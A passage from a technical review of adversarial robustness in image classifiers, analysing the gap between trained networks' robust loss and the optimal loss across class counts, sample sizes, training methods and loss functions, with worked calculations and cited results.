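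They suggest two possible causes for the gap. The network may not be expressive enough, so that no setting of its weights produces a classifier close to the optimum. Or the problem may be optimisation, where good weights exist but training does not find them. Their experiments with larger networks, and with the hardest images removed from training, did not settle the question.

The paper lists larger networks, additional data and soft labels as possible ways to reduce the gap, but does not try to close it. Soft labels set the target probability below 1 for some images, such as those where the optimal classifier must split its probability between classes. Additional data seems more likely to help with new images than with this gap, since the networks already fail on their training images.

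## Does the gap grow with the number of classes?

The gap widens with the number of classes only if the losses of trained networks rise faster than the optimal loss. Dai and colleagues inferred that the gap does widen by comparing their own results with two-class results from earlier papers. Simple arguments show that the optimal loss, on average, stays level or rises as the number of classes grows, and suggest that trained networks do worse too. Experiments are needed to determine which rises faster, but no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of the number of classes.

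### How the optimum changes

Suppose K classes are equally frequent. For a subset C of m classes, let L*_C be the optimal robust loss when only those classes occur. Averaged over all subsets of size m, this loss is at most the optimum for the full problem:

average of L*_C over all m-class subsets ≤ L*

This is because a classifier for the subset can rule out the other K − m classes, which makes its task easier. The proof takes four steps.

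1. Take an optimal soft classifier h for all K classes, and let ℓ_i be its robust loss on class i. The classes are equally frequent, so L* is the average of the K values ℓ_i.
2. For a subset C, build a classifier that copies h's probabilities for the classes in C and gives whatever is left over to any class in C. The true label gets at least as much probability as before at every input, so the robust loss on class i is still at most ℓ_i.
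3. L*_C is therefore at most the average of ℓ_i over the classes in C.
4. Every class belongs to the same number of subsets, so averaging over all subsets gives the average of all K values ℓ_i, which is L*.

The same argument applies to the m-class subsets of each set of m + 1 classes, so the average optimum cannot decrease as the number of classes grows from two to K.

This inequality is related to, but weaker than, the bounds from the games in which the classifier sees a list of possible classes. The attacker chooses the list in those games, but here it is random. With m = 2, setting every s_ij in the coupling bound to 1/(K − 1) gives the average two-class optimum. The coupling bound uses the best s, so it is at least as high as that average.

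The result holds only on average across pairs of classes. Suppose classes A and B contain identical images and class C is far from both. The optimal loss is 1/2 for A against B and 0 for the other two pairs, an average of 1/6. With all three classes it is 1/3, because a classifier can get every C image and half of the rest right. Adding C to A and B therefore lowers the optimal loss from 1/2 to 1/3. In real datasets, too, some pairs of classes are harder to separate than others.

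There is also a limit on how fast the optimum can rise. Let ā be the average two-class optimum over all pairs. Combine the optimal hard classifiers for all the pairs into one classifier that outputs whichever class beats all its rivals. It gets an image right under attack whenever the K − 1 pairwise classifiers that involve the true class all do. Adding up their errors gives

ā ≤ L* ≤ (K − 1) ā

If the average pair of classes has an optimal loss of 0.001, the optimal loss for ten classes is at most 0.009. If no two images of different classes conflict, the optimal loss is zero for any number of classes. So at small budgets, the optimal loss stays close to zero as classes are added, and the gap is almost equal to the trained network's loss.

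### Why trained networks should do worse

A network with K outputs gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. An image is safe only if its true class outscores every other class throughout the ε-ball around the image, so an attack succeeds if any other class wins at even one point in the ball.

For a given true class, the pairwise error for a rival class is the share of images on which the attacker can raise the rival's score above the true class's score. The K-class error is at least the largest of the K − 1 pairwise errors and at most their sum, depending on how often the same images fail against several rivals. With 10 classes and every pairwise error at 0.05, it ranges from 0.05, if the same images fail against every rival, to 0.45, if no image fails against more than one.

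| Classes | The same images fail against every rival | Failures are independent | No image fails against two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The middle column is 1 − 0.95^(K−1). A small weakness in each pairwise comparison could become a large error with ten classes, even though the optimal error stays at zero. This compounding is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a wider gap with more classes.

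However, failures against different rival classes are unlikely to be independent. With a hundred classes, the formula for independent failures gives an error of 0.994, which is worse than guessing. An unusual or blurred image may have a low score for its true class, which makes it vulnerable to many rivals at once. A perturbation that lowers the true class's score also makes it easier for every rival to exceed that score. Because these failures overlap, the total error is lower than it would be if they were independent.

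The pairwise errors are also unlikely to be equal. Dai and colleagues found high optimal losses for only a few pairs of classes. Trained networks may not fail on the same pairs, but if they do, most added classes will add little error. For example, if the pairwise error is 0.05 with one rival class and 0.005 with each of the other eight, the ten-class error is at most 0.09.

The same bound limits how much of the three-class CIFAR-10 result the class count can explain. With three classes, the error is at most twice the average pairwise error, so a loss of 0.6 requires an average pairwise error of at least 0.3. If this network had to choose between only two classes, the true one and a wrong one picked at random, its robust loss would still be at least 0.3, or half the three-class loss, at a perturbation budget where the optimal loss is near zero.

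A network trained on only two classes could do better than a K-class network restricted to the same pair, because it has only one distinction to learn. It could also do worse, because training does not always find the best available network. If two-class networks do at least as well on average, then the loss of trained networks, like the optimal loss, cannot fall on average as classes are added.

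### Allowing for chance

Part of any increase in the gap comes from how it is measured, because random guessing has a higher loss when there are more classes. If the optimal loss is zero and every trained network guesses at random, the gap grows from 0.5 with two classes to 0.9 with ten, with no difference in how well the networks learned.

A simple correction divides the gap by the distance from the optimum to chance:

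normalised gap = (achieved loss − L*) / (chance loss − L*)

The value is 0 for an optimal classifier and 1 for a guessing one. It exceeds 1 if the network does worse than guessing.

The published papers do not report this ratio, so the values below are calculated from their rounded CIFAR-10 losses, with the optimum taken as zero throughout.

| Problem | Budget ε | Achieved loss | Chance loss | Normalised gap |
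|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, PGD or TRADES | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 classes, training has failed | Just above 1.5 | 0.5 if the network guesses | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 classes, TRADES | Where the optimum is near 0 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| 10 classes, best certified network | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 10 classes, best certified network | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

The second row is conditional because Bhagoji and colleagues describe training beyond ε = 1.5 as "unable to converge", which doesn't necessarily mean that the loss is 0.5. If the network does guess, the two-class gap is smaller than the three-class gap before normalisation (0.5 against 0.6) but slightly larger after it (1 against 0.9). In that case, Dai and colleagues' main example doesn't show that training works less well with three classes than with two.

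The comparison at ε = 1.0 is more favourable to their claim, with a normalised gap of 0 for two classes and 0.67 for ten. But the ten-class figure is a certified loss, probably on test images, while the two-class figure comes from attacks on training images. A ten-class network trained and attacked the same way as the two-class one could have a much lower loss than 0.6.

When the optimum approaches chance, the denominator of the normalised gap shrinks, so small measurement errors change the ratio a lot. On three MNIST digits at ε = 4, where the optimum is 0.408, a network that guesses has a normalised gap of 1 even though its absolute gap is 0.258.

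A defender of the original claim can also reply that absolute error matters most to users. A system with a robust loss of 0.6 fails on 60 of every 100 attacked images, and those failures matter to the user even if guessing would have failed on 90. If all 60 errors are avoidable, the absolute gap gives the number that better training could remove, which is a good reason to report it. But Dai and colleagues also concluded that training methods "struggle more to fit training data with more classes". The absolute gap alone cannot support that claim, because it doesn't account for the greater difficulty of guessing well among ten classes than among two.

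Restricting one trained network to random pairs of classes would give a measure that does not depend on chance in this way. The network's average robust loss on these pairs would have the same range for any number of classes K, and computing it would require new attacks but no new training.

### What else differs between the experiments

The two-class and three-class experiments on CIFAR-10 differ in the number of classes and in almost everything else. Some of these other differences would make the three-class gap look wider, and others narrower.

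| Difference | Two classes (2019) | Three classes (2023) | Likely effect on the three-class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack used for evaluation | PGD | APGD | Wider, because APGD finds more errors |
| Choice of classes | Cat, horse | Plane, bird, ship | Wider, because these images are closer to other classes |
| Training time | 200 epochs | 100 epochs | Wider, if 100 epochs are too few |
| Training images | 4,000 | 3,000 | Narrower, because there is less to fit |
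| Network | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | Narrower, because the network is larger |
| Training method | PGD | TRADES | Unclear, because neither method is reliably better |

On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the classes in the three-class problem are on average closer to the nearest images from other classes than the classes in the two-class problem are. These distances take all ten classes into account, so they only roughly indicate how hard each smaller problem is.

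The gap also depends on the budget. On CIFAR-10, the two-class gap can be zero at ε = 1.0 and may be 0.5 just above ε = 1.5. A comparison between class counts could therefore come out either way, depending on the budgets used for the reported results.

The comparison between three and ten classes within the 2023 paper is easier to interpret, because the networks and the evaluation attack stayed largely the same. But the three-class network had 3,000 CIFAR-10 training images to fit and the ten-class network had 50,000, so a higher loss could come from the additional images, the additional classes or both.

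A direct test would be to train the same network, with the same method and budget, on many subsets of CIFAR-10 classes. There are 45 pairs and 120 triples, so averaging over them would remove most of the effect of class choice. Bounding the optimum for each subset on the same images takes little compute. The test would need two versions, one with the total number of images fixed and one with the number per class fixed, because adding classes changes one or the other.

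### Experiments that vary the number of classes

Two studies have deliberately varied the number of classes, but on networks without adversarial training. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained nine MNIST classifiers, starting with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time up to all ten. In one series they used every available image of the chosen digits, and in the other they used 10,000 images in total, divided equally among the classes. They attacked each classifier with a single gradient step of varying size, using only test images of the digits it had learned.

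Accuracy under attack fell in both series as the number of digits rose. A growing training set was not responsible, because the second series kept the total number of images fixed and accuracy still fell. The number of images per class did fall, however, from 5,000 with two digits to 1,000 with ten. Li, Fan and colleagues chose MNIST because a classifier can reach similar clean accuracy on two digits and on ten, which makes the fall under attack easier to interpret than on a dataset where adding classes also lowers clean accuracy.

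*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019) reports a similar experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They too added classes in label order, but used several attacks, including PGD. They counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy did not directly affect the result. Robustness again tended to fall as they added classes. They attribute this to more complicated decision boundaries, which leave more places where a small change to an image moves it from one class to another.

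Both studies support the argument about rival classes, but the order in which they added classes is a weakness. On MNIST, the digits 7, 8 and 9 were added last. The pairs hardest to separate under an ℓ2 attack, 4–9 and 7–9, appear only once 9 is added, so some of the fall may reflect which digits came last. Neither study averaged over different subsets or corrected for chance.

More importantly, neither measured the gap after adversarial training. An undefended network can be easy to fool because nothing in its training penalised small margins, and adding classes may shrink those margins further. Adversarial training directly penalises errors inside the ε-ball, so the gap that remains might depend differently on the number of classes.

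There is also evidence in the other direction. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) found that networks trained with finer, ten-class labels were more robust on a two-class task than those trained with two-class labels. These networks also had only standard training.

Their theory explains how this can happen. The data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance √d from the origin. Under their assumptions, when gradient descent trains a two-layer network on two-class labels, each hidden neuron learns roughly an average of the cluster centres in one class.

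This average is easy to attack. At the centre of a cluster in the first class, the difference between the two class scores is proportional to d. An attacker can move away from all the first class's centres and towards all the second's at once, which lowers the difference by √(kd) per unit of distance, so the prediction changes at a distance of about √(d/k). A classifier that treats each cluster separately can withstand changes of order √d, because different centres are √(2d) apart. With a hundred clusters, averaging reduces the robust radius by a factor of about ten.

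When Li, Pan and colleagues gave the network a separate label for each cluster, it learned the individual centres. Combining its outputs into two classes then gave a classifier with a robust radius of order √d. Training with more classes can help robustness, as long as confusing clusters of the same final class doesn't count as an error.

This result is consistent with the argument about pairwise errors. Merging a ten-class network's answers into two groups can only make them more accurate, because correct answers stay correct and some errors disappear. For the same reason, merging classes cannot raise the optimal error. But the result counts against the simpler idea that learning more classes always makes a network less robust. The additional labels may teach the network better features while also giving the attacker more targets.

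### Benchmarks with more classes

Leaderboards cover more classes and better training methods than the gap studies, but they measure errors on test images. The RobustBench model list of Croce and colleagues includes 75 defended networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. The best has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, slightly below the 75.28% in Bunzel's later catalogue. The original TRADES network ranks 64th, at 53.08%. Dai and colleagues trained with TRADES, so newer methods might leave a smaller gap with ten classes if their advantage extends to training images and larger budgets.

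MeanSparse, one of the methods on the list, has reached about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. Its loss of 0.55 is about 56% of the 0.99 loss from random guessing. For the best CIFAR-10 network, the loss is 27% of the loss from guessing, so the higher guessing loss on CIFAR-100 does not by itself explain the difference between the two datasets.

A larger gap on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 might be due to the number of images per class. Both training sets contain 50,000 images, which is 5,000 per class for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100. Having fewer examples per class makes it harder to classify new images correctly, with or without an attack. The classes of CIFAR-100 are also more alike, since they include several kinds of tree, fish and flower. Leaderboard results can't separate these effects from the effect of the number of classes.

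The downward trend does not continue on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. MeanSparse reached about 62% robust accuracy there, well above its CIFAR-100 result. Robust accuracy therefore depends on more than the number of classes. The ImageNet budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-100 budget, and the dataset has larger pictures and about 1,300 training images per class.

Under ℓ2, the benchmark budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The best network on the list has a robust accuracy of 84.97% at that budget, so this ten-class network has a loss of 0.15 on images it has never seen. Two-class training fails on its own training images when the budget is just over three times as large, and the three-class network had a loss of 0.57 at ε = 3. Spread evenly over the image, a change of size 0.5 moves each colour value by about 2 steps out of 255, and a change of size 3 moves it by about 14. Across these experiments,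 the size of the budget affects the loss at least as strongly as the number of classes does.

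## What a training-set optimum says about unseen data

The gap studies compute optimal losses from finite samples. Nobody knows the distribution that produced MNIST or CIFAR-10, so Dai and colleagues treat the training images as the whole distribution. If this training-set optimum is zero, a classifier can attain it by memorising the training images and copying the label of the nearest one. The population optimum, the lowest robust loss on the distribution behind the sample, may be much higher.

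### Three parts of the error on new images

Let R_train and R_pop be a network's robust loss on its training images and on the population, and let L*_train and L*_pop be the two optima. The gaps to optimal are G_train = R_train − L*_train and G_pop = R_pop − L*_pop. The network's error on new images then splits into three parts:

R_pop = L*_pop + G_train + (G_pop − G_train)

L*_pop is the error that no classifier can avoid. G_train measures the failure to fit the training set robustly, and G_pop − G_train measures the failure to generalise, which is how much the gap widens on new images. Test images give an estimate of R_pop, but L*_pop is unknown, so experiments rarely separate unavoidable errors from poor generalisation.

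The multi-class attack experiments of Dai and colleagues measure only G_train, which leaves out generalisation and the population optimum.

G_train can be zero for a network that does little better than guessing on new images under attack. The ResNet-18 that Bhagoji and colleagues trained on cats and horses in 2021 made no errors under attack on its training images at ε = 1.0, but its robust accuracy on test images was just above 50%. By contrast, the same study's Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 4.6 had nearly the same cross-entropy under attack on training images (0.349) as on test images (0.348), while the training-set optimum was 0.305. Its measured shortfall therefore came from failing to fit the training set.

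A large G_train does not always mean that a better classifier exists for new images. If two classes overlap completely in the population but not in the sample, a network that guesses has a G_train of 0.5, even though no classifier could do better on new images.

### Why samples understate the population optimum

The optimal loss on a random sample is, on average, at most the optimal loss on the population, L*_pop. The best classifier for the population has an average loss of L*_pop over random samples, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample. The same reasoning, applied to random subsets of a sample, shows that the average optimal loss cannot fall as the sample grows.

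Bhagoji and colleagues found that the optimum rose as they added images, because more images bring more conflicts. Dai and colleagues give figures for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The full training set has roughly six times as many images per class as the other two samples in this table.

| Budget ε | 1,000 training images per class | Full training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
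| 2.5 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| 3.0 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 0.077 |
| 3.5 | 0.228 | 0.259 | 0.218 |

At ε = 3, the larger sample raises the optimum by a quarter. At ε = 2, the optimum more than doubles, but the values are tiny. The optimum for the test set, with about 1,000 images per class, is close to that for a training sample of the same size, so the training images don't seem unusually easy or hard to separate. However, the test-set optimum is for a classifier built using the test labels, so it does not predict how well a classifier built from the training images would do on the test set.

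With synthetic data, one can calculate the population optimum and compare it with the sample optimum. Bhagoji and colleagues drew samples from two Gaussian classes in 100 dimensions, with opposite means and independent noise whose variance differed between coordinates. They computed the optimal cross-entropy for the population from a formula and for the samples with their algorithm. At small budgets, no two sampled points from different classes conflicted, so the optimal cross-entropy for the samples was zero, as the optimal 0-1 loss would be. The population optimum was still well above zero because the classes overlap. In two dimensions, the two optima were close.

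The difference arises because distances add up over coordinates. Two independent points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions are about √(2d) apart, which is 2 for d = 2 and 14 for d = 100. As an extreme case, suppose both classes follow this Gaussian, so every classifier has error 1/2 even without an attacker. A sample of 1,000 points per class contains a million pairs with different labels. In two dimensions, the closest pair is typically about 0.002 apart, so no classifier can be robust at both points once ε reaches about 0.001. In 100 dimensions, the closest pair is still about 9.6 apart, so the training-set optimum stays at zero until ε reaches about 4.8.

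Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The understatement should therefore be smaller than for a Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, but it is hard to tell how much smaller from a single sample. The MNIST figures show the effect of six times as many images, but not what the optimum would be with unlimited data.

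### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes are under ℓ∞. They call a dataset r-separated if every two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. The last column below is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, which is the budget at which the first conflict appears.

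| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | First training conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a dataset built from some of the ImageNet classes, exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels. This removes three of 73,257 images from SVHN. At the usual budgets, no two of the remaining training images conflict. The training-set optimum under ℓ∞ is therefore zero on all four datasets, including CIFAR-10 with all ten classes.

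Yang and colleagues also prove that if a whole distribution is r-separated, some classifier makes no errors against an attacker with budget r. The proof is essentially the nearest-image argument, with all possible examples of each class in place of the training images. They conclude that the loss of accuracy that usually comes with robustness results from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. They also report proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of these datasets.

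The theorem assumes that the classes are separated across the whole population, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured separation only in samples. They argue that any close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none appear even between the test and training sets. This is weak evidence in high dimensions. The two identical Gaussian classes in the earlier example would pass the same check, because new points would also be far from every training point.

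Separation also doesn't determine where the boundary belongs. A test image of a horse might be 0.25 from the nearest deer in the training set and 0.30 from the nearest horse. It conflicts with neither at the usual budget, but the nearest-image rule classifies it as a deer. A classifier that memorised all the images would be robust on both the training and test sets, but the training set alone isn't enough to identify it.

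### Unavoidable errors and changed labels

Other researchers have tried to estimate the unavoidable error on the population. Without an attacker, this is called the Bayes error, and it is above zero when the same input can come with different labels. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend the idea to attacks, which raise the Bayes error by making the classes overlap more. They calculate that no classifier can have a certified robust accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. They also note that the best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which is within five points of the estimated limit.

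This result is compatible with the separation measurements because Yang and colleagues measured distances between actual images, while Zhang and Sun accounted for uncertainty about the distribution that produced them. Any limit estimated in this second way depends on assumptions about what lies between the sampled images. If the assumed distribution spreads each class too widely, the classes overlap too much and the limit is too strict. The 67.49% figure is therefore more open to dispute than the training-set optimum of zero, though it concerns the more important quantity. It also holds only for the perturbation budget used to compute it, so it does not apply directly to leaderboard results.

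Some of the unavoidable error comes from requiring the right label at every point in the ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, a 2024 follow-up, considers probabilistic robustness, a weaker requirement that allows errors at a small share of nearby points. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but the lower bound on the classifier's error is the same as the bound for an ordinary attacker with a much smaller budget.

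Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, raise a different objection, that the definition of robust loss assumes an image keeps its label throughout the ball. They made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign a different class, while provably robust networks kept giving the original label. The robust loss counts that answer as correct, although a person would call it wrong. They also show that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make networks more prone to this error.

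Such changes can raise the population optimum without affecting the training-set optimum. Suppose the attacker can turn a 3 into what people read as an 8. If the training set contains no 8 close enough to the altered image, a classifier can score perfectly by still answering 3. But if the population contains real 8s like it, every hard classifier must misclassify either the altered 3 or those 8s. This matters more at the ℓ2 budgets of 3 or 4 in the gap studies than at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, because a larger change can more easily turn one object into another.

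### Robust overfitting

Practitioners often train ordinary deep networks for as long as they can, and this rarely harms accuracy on new images. In adversarial training, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that fitting the training set more closely considerably reduces robust accuracy on test images. This happened on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Early stopping, which ends training before robust accuracy falls, matched the gains of almost all the newer training methods they examined. None of the other standard remedies they tried, including data augmentation, did much better on its own.

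The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues show how much robust loss can differ between training and test images. The losses are for ten classes at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, calculated from the accuracies they reported under ten steps of PGD. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation.

| Training method | Robust loss, training images | Robust loss, test images |
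|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.066 | 0.565 |
| PGD training with dropout | 0.129 | 0.569 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 0.088 | 0.514 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 0.212 | 0.477 |

The training-set optimum is zero here, so the first column is also the training gap. Under this attack, PGD training leaves about 7% of training images and more than half of test images misclassified. AutoAttack would find more errors in both columns. Still, most of the shortfall at this budget comes from poor generalisation or unavoidable error, and little comes from failure to fit the training set. Dai and colleagues' finding that networks cannot fit several classes therefore applies to the larger ℓ2 budgets they tested, but not to every budget in use.

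Dropout narrows the difference between training and test loss, mainly by worsening the fit to the training images. With TRADES, the training loss rises by 12 points and the test loss falls by less than 4. With PGD training, the test loss does not improve. Early stopping also worsens the training fit, in exchange for better results on new images. A network chosen for its test performance may therefore have a larger training gap than one trained to the end, so closing that gap is not a reliable way to improve a defence.

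The 2024 paper *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise. It works mainly with networks whose outputs cannot change faster than their inputs.

### How many examples robust learning needs

One reason for poor generalisation may be that robust learning needs more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that even for a simple distribution, learning to classify robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify accurately. This holds for every training algorithm and type of model. They found a similar difference in experiments on image datasets.

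For a mixture of two Gaussians in d dimensions, learning a classifier that is robust under ℓ∞ requires more examples than learning one that is accurate on clean inputs, by a factor of order √d. A linear classifier gives some intuition for this gap. It estimates each weight from the data, so each weight contains some random error. On clean inputs, these errors largely cancel in the classifier's score. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where the errors accumulate. More data shrinks these errors until the attacker can no longer exploit them.

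The classes in this example overlap, whereas image classes appear to be well separated. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021) therefore studies two classes that some linear classifier separates with no errors under attack. With n training examples, a standard algorithm has an expected error of order 1/n on clean data. But for any learning algorithm, there is a distribution of this kind on which the expected robust loss is at least of order d/n. When the margin is only just as wide as the attack budget, the learner must place the boundary precisely, which requires enough examples near the margin.

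The extra examples are not needed if the classes are further apart. If some linear classifier can withstand a budget of ε + γ, an algorithm by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has expected robust loss at budget ε of at most order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the diameter of the data and n is the number of examples. This bound does not depend on the dimension. Doubling the spare margin γ divides it by four, as does quadrupling n.

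CIFAR-10 has spare room in this sense, since its closest training images are more than three times as far apart as they would need to be to avoid a conflict under the usual ℓ∞ attack. However, the theorem requires a linear boundary with room on both sides, and separation between individual images does not guarantee one. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, likewise reports that the number of examples needed depends on the distribution. These theorems make too little training data a plausible cause of the poor test results, but they do not show how much of the CIFAR-10 shortfall it explains.

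### Synthetic data and scale

Researchers have tested the shortage directly by training on images from generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted the loss on attacked test images to a formula:

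L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. For good synthetic images, the most efficient way to use extra computing power was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

They used this guidance to train the network that tops the RobustBench list at ε = 8/255. Its robust accuracy of 73.71% was about 3 points above the previous best. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, while the PGD-trained network of Yang and colleagues had 43.5% under a weaker attack. These networks differ in size, training method and data, so extra data cannot be credited with the whole improvement, but according to the fitted formula, a shortage of data causes part of the loss.

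In the runs behind the formula, the networks saw almost every synthetic image only once, so they had little chance to memorise any. If the synthetic images matched real ones exactly, the loss on new training images would equal the loss on test images. More data can thus turn a failure to generalise into a failure to fit the training set, which now contains many millions of images. The training-set optimum might also be higher for this larger set than for the original 50,000 images, because more images can conflict.

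The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. This limit is extrapolated far beyond the experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues. It applies to the kind of network and training they used, and another method might do better. If the prediction is right, the population optimum at this budget is at most about 0.1, since a network of this kind would eventually reach that loss.

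To examine the remaining errors, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. The people averaged about 64% correct. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. An attack aimed at people instead of the network might lower their accuracy.

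Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the image now appeared to show another class. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. This supports the objection of Tramèr and colleagues at the standard budget, although the exact count relies on only three labellers, all from the same team.

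Invalid images account for at most 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error. The other 19 or more come from images the labellers could recognise, so a better classifier could probably get many of them right. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy through scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data.

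## Whether the training loss explains the gap

Adversarial training minimises cross-entropy, but the gap to the optimal robust classifier is measured in errors. A network could in principle reach the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack and still make more errors than necessary. If trained networks did this, the choice of loss would explain the gap. Checking this requires knowing the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier could reach under attack, which Bhagoji and colleagues calculated for two classes in 2021.

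### The lowest cross-entropy with two classes

Under attack, an example v adds −log q_v to the cross-entropy, because the attacker picks the point where the true label has its lowest probability. The q values that a classifier can achieve don't depend on the loss. The constraints from the 0-1 problem therefore still apply, and only the objective changes:

minimise −Σ_v p_v log q_v, subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every example and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair

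The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so every local minimum is global. Information theorists call the minimum value the graph entropy, which first came up in a coding problem.

Suppose two examples with weights 0.7 and 0.3 conflict, and let q be the probability that the classifier gives the heavier example's label at the point they share. The expected 0-1 loss is lowest at q = 1, where it is 0.3. Cross-entropy is infinite there, because the lighter example's label has probability zero. Minimising −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q) instead gives q = 0.7, with a cross-entropy of 0.611. A classifier that drew its label at random with these probabilities would be wrong 42% of the time. But evaluations use only the likelier label, which is the heavier example's, so the error is again 0.3.

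General-purpose solvers are slow on this program, so Bhagoji and colleagues wrote an algorithm that solves a series of simpler problems.

1. Guess that all A examples have the same q and all B examples have the same q, equal to each class's share of the total weight.
2. Rescale the weights so that both classes have the same total, and find the heaviest set of examples without conflicts. If this set is no heavier than one whole class, the guess is right.
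3. Otherwise, the examples in the set need a q at least as high as the guess, and the others need one no higher. Group the A examples in the set with the B examples outside it, and the remaining A examples with the remaining B examples. Start again at step 1 for each group.

The line example from the two-class section has A examples at 0 and 1.5 and B examples at 2 and 5, each with weight 1/4. At ε = 1, the example at 2 conflicts with both A examples. The first guess is 1/2 for every example, but the examples at 0, 1.5 and 5 have no conflicts with each other and together outweigh either class. The algorithm therefore separates the example at 5, which gets q = 1, from the other three. Class A has two thirds of the weight in that group of three, so the new guess is 2/3 for the examples at 0 and 1.5 and 1/3 for the one at 2, which passes the test.

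The resulting cross-entropy is 0.477. At ε = 0.5, where only 1.5 and 2 conflict, it is 0.347. The optimal 0-1 loss is 1/4 at both budgets, so a conflict can raise cross-entropy without causing additional errors.

On the image datasets, the algorithm finds the optimum in tens of seconds, up to 3,000 times faster than the general-purpose solver that Bhagoji and colleagues tried.

### From probabilities back to labels

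In both examples, choosing the likelier label gives the fewest possible errors, and with two classes it always does. An optimal attack on the cross-entropy moves conflicting examples to shared points, where the two classes occur in proportions q_u and q_v, which add up to 1. At each of these points, any classifier's errors weigh at least as much as the rarer class. Choosing the likelier label gets every example with q above 1/2 right under any attack, and the remaining examples weigh exactly as much as the rarer classes at the shared points, so no classifier can do better. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) shows more generally that, with two classes, any optimal attack on the surrogate loss is also an optimal attack on the error rate.

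If two conflicting examples are both tied at q = 1/2, a classifier that breaks ties differently at different points can get both wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid this by assigning all such examples to the same class.

With three classes, no tie-breaking rule matches the best soft classifier on the triangle, where three equally weighted examples conflict only in pairs. The cross-entropy optimum there is q = (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which is also the best soft classifier for the 0-1 loss, with a loss of 1/2. Two classes tie at each midpoint. If the classifier ranks class 1 above class 2 and class 2 above class 3, it gets one example right and its loss is 2/3. If it breaks the ties in a circle, with 1 beating 2, 2 beating 3 and 3 beating 1, every example is misclassified at one of its midpoints and the loss is 1.

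A network whose probabilities are very slightly off 1/2 could have either loss while its cross-entropy is almost exactly optimal. Even with unequal weights, the optimum stays at q = 1/2 for all three examples as long as none has more than half the total weight.

### Trained networks and the cross-entropy optimum

In Bhagoji and colleagues' 2021 experiments, PGD training brought the ResNet-18's cross-entropy under AutoAttack close to the optimum on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images. The 0-1 loss stayed much further from its optimum.

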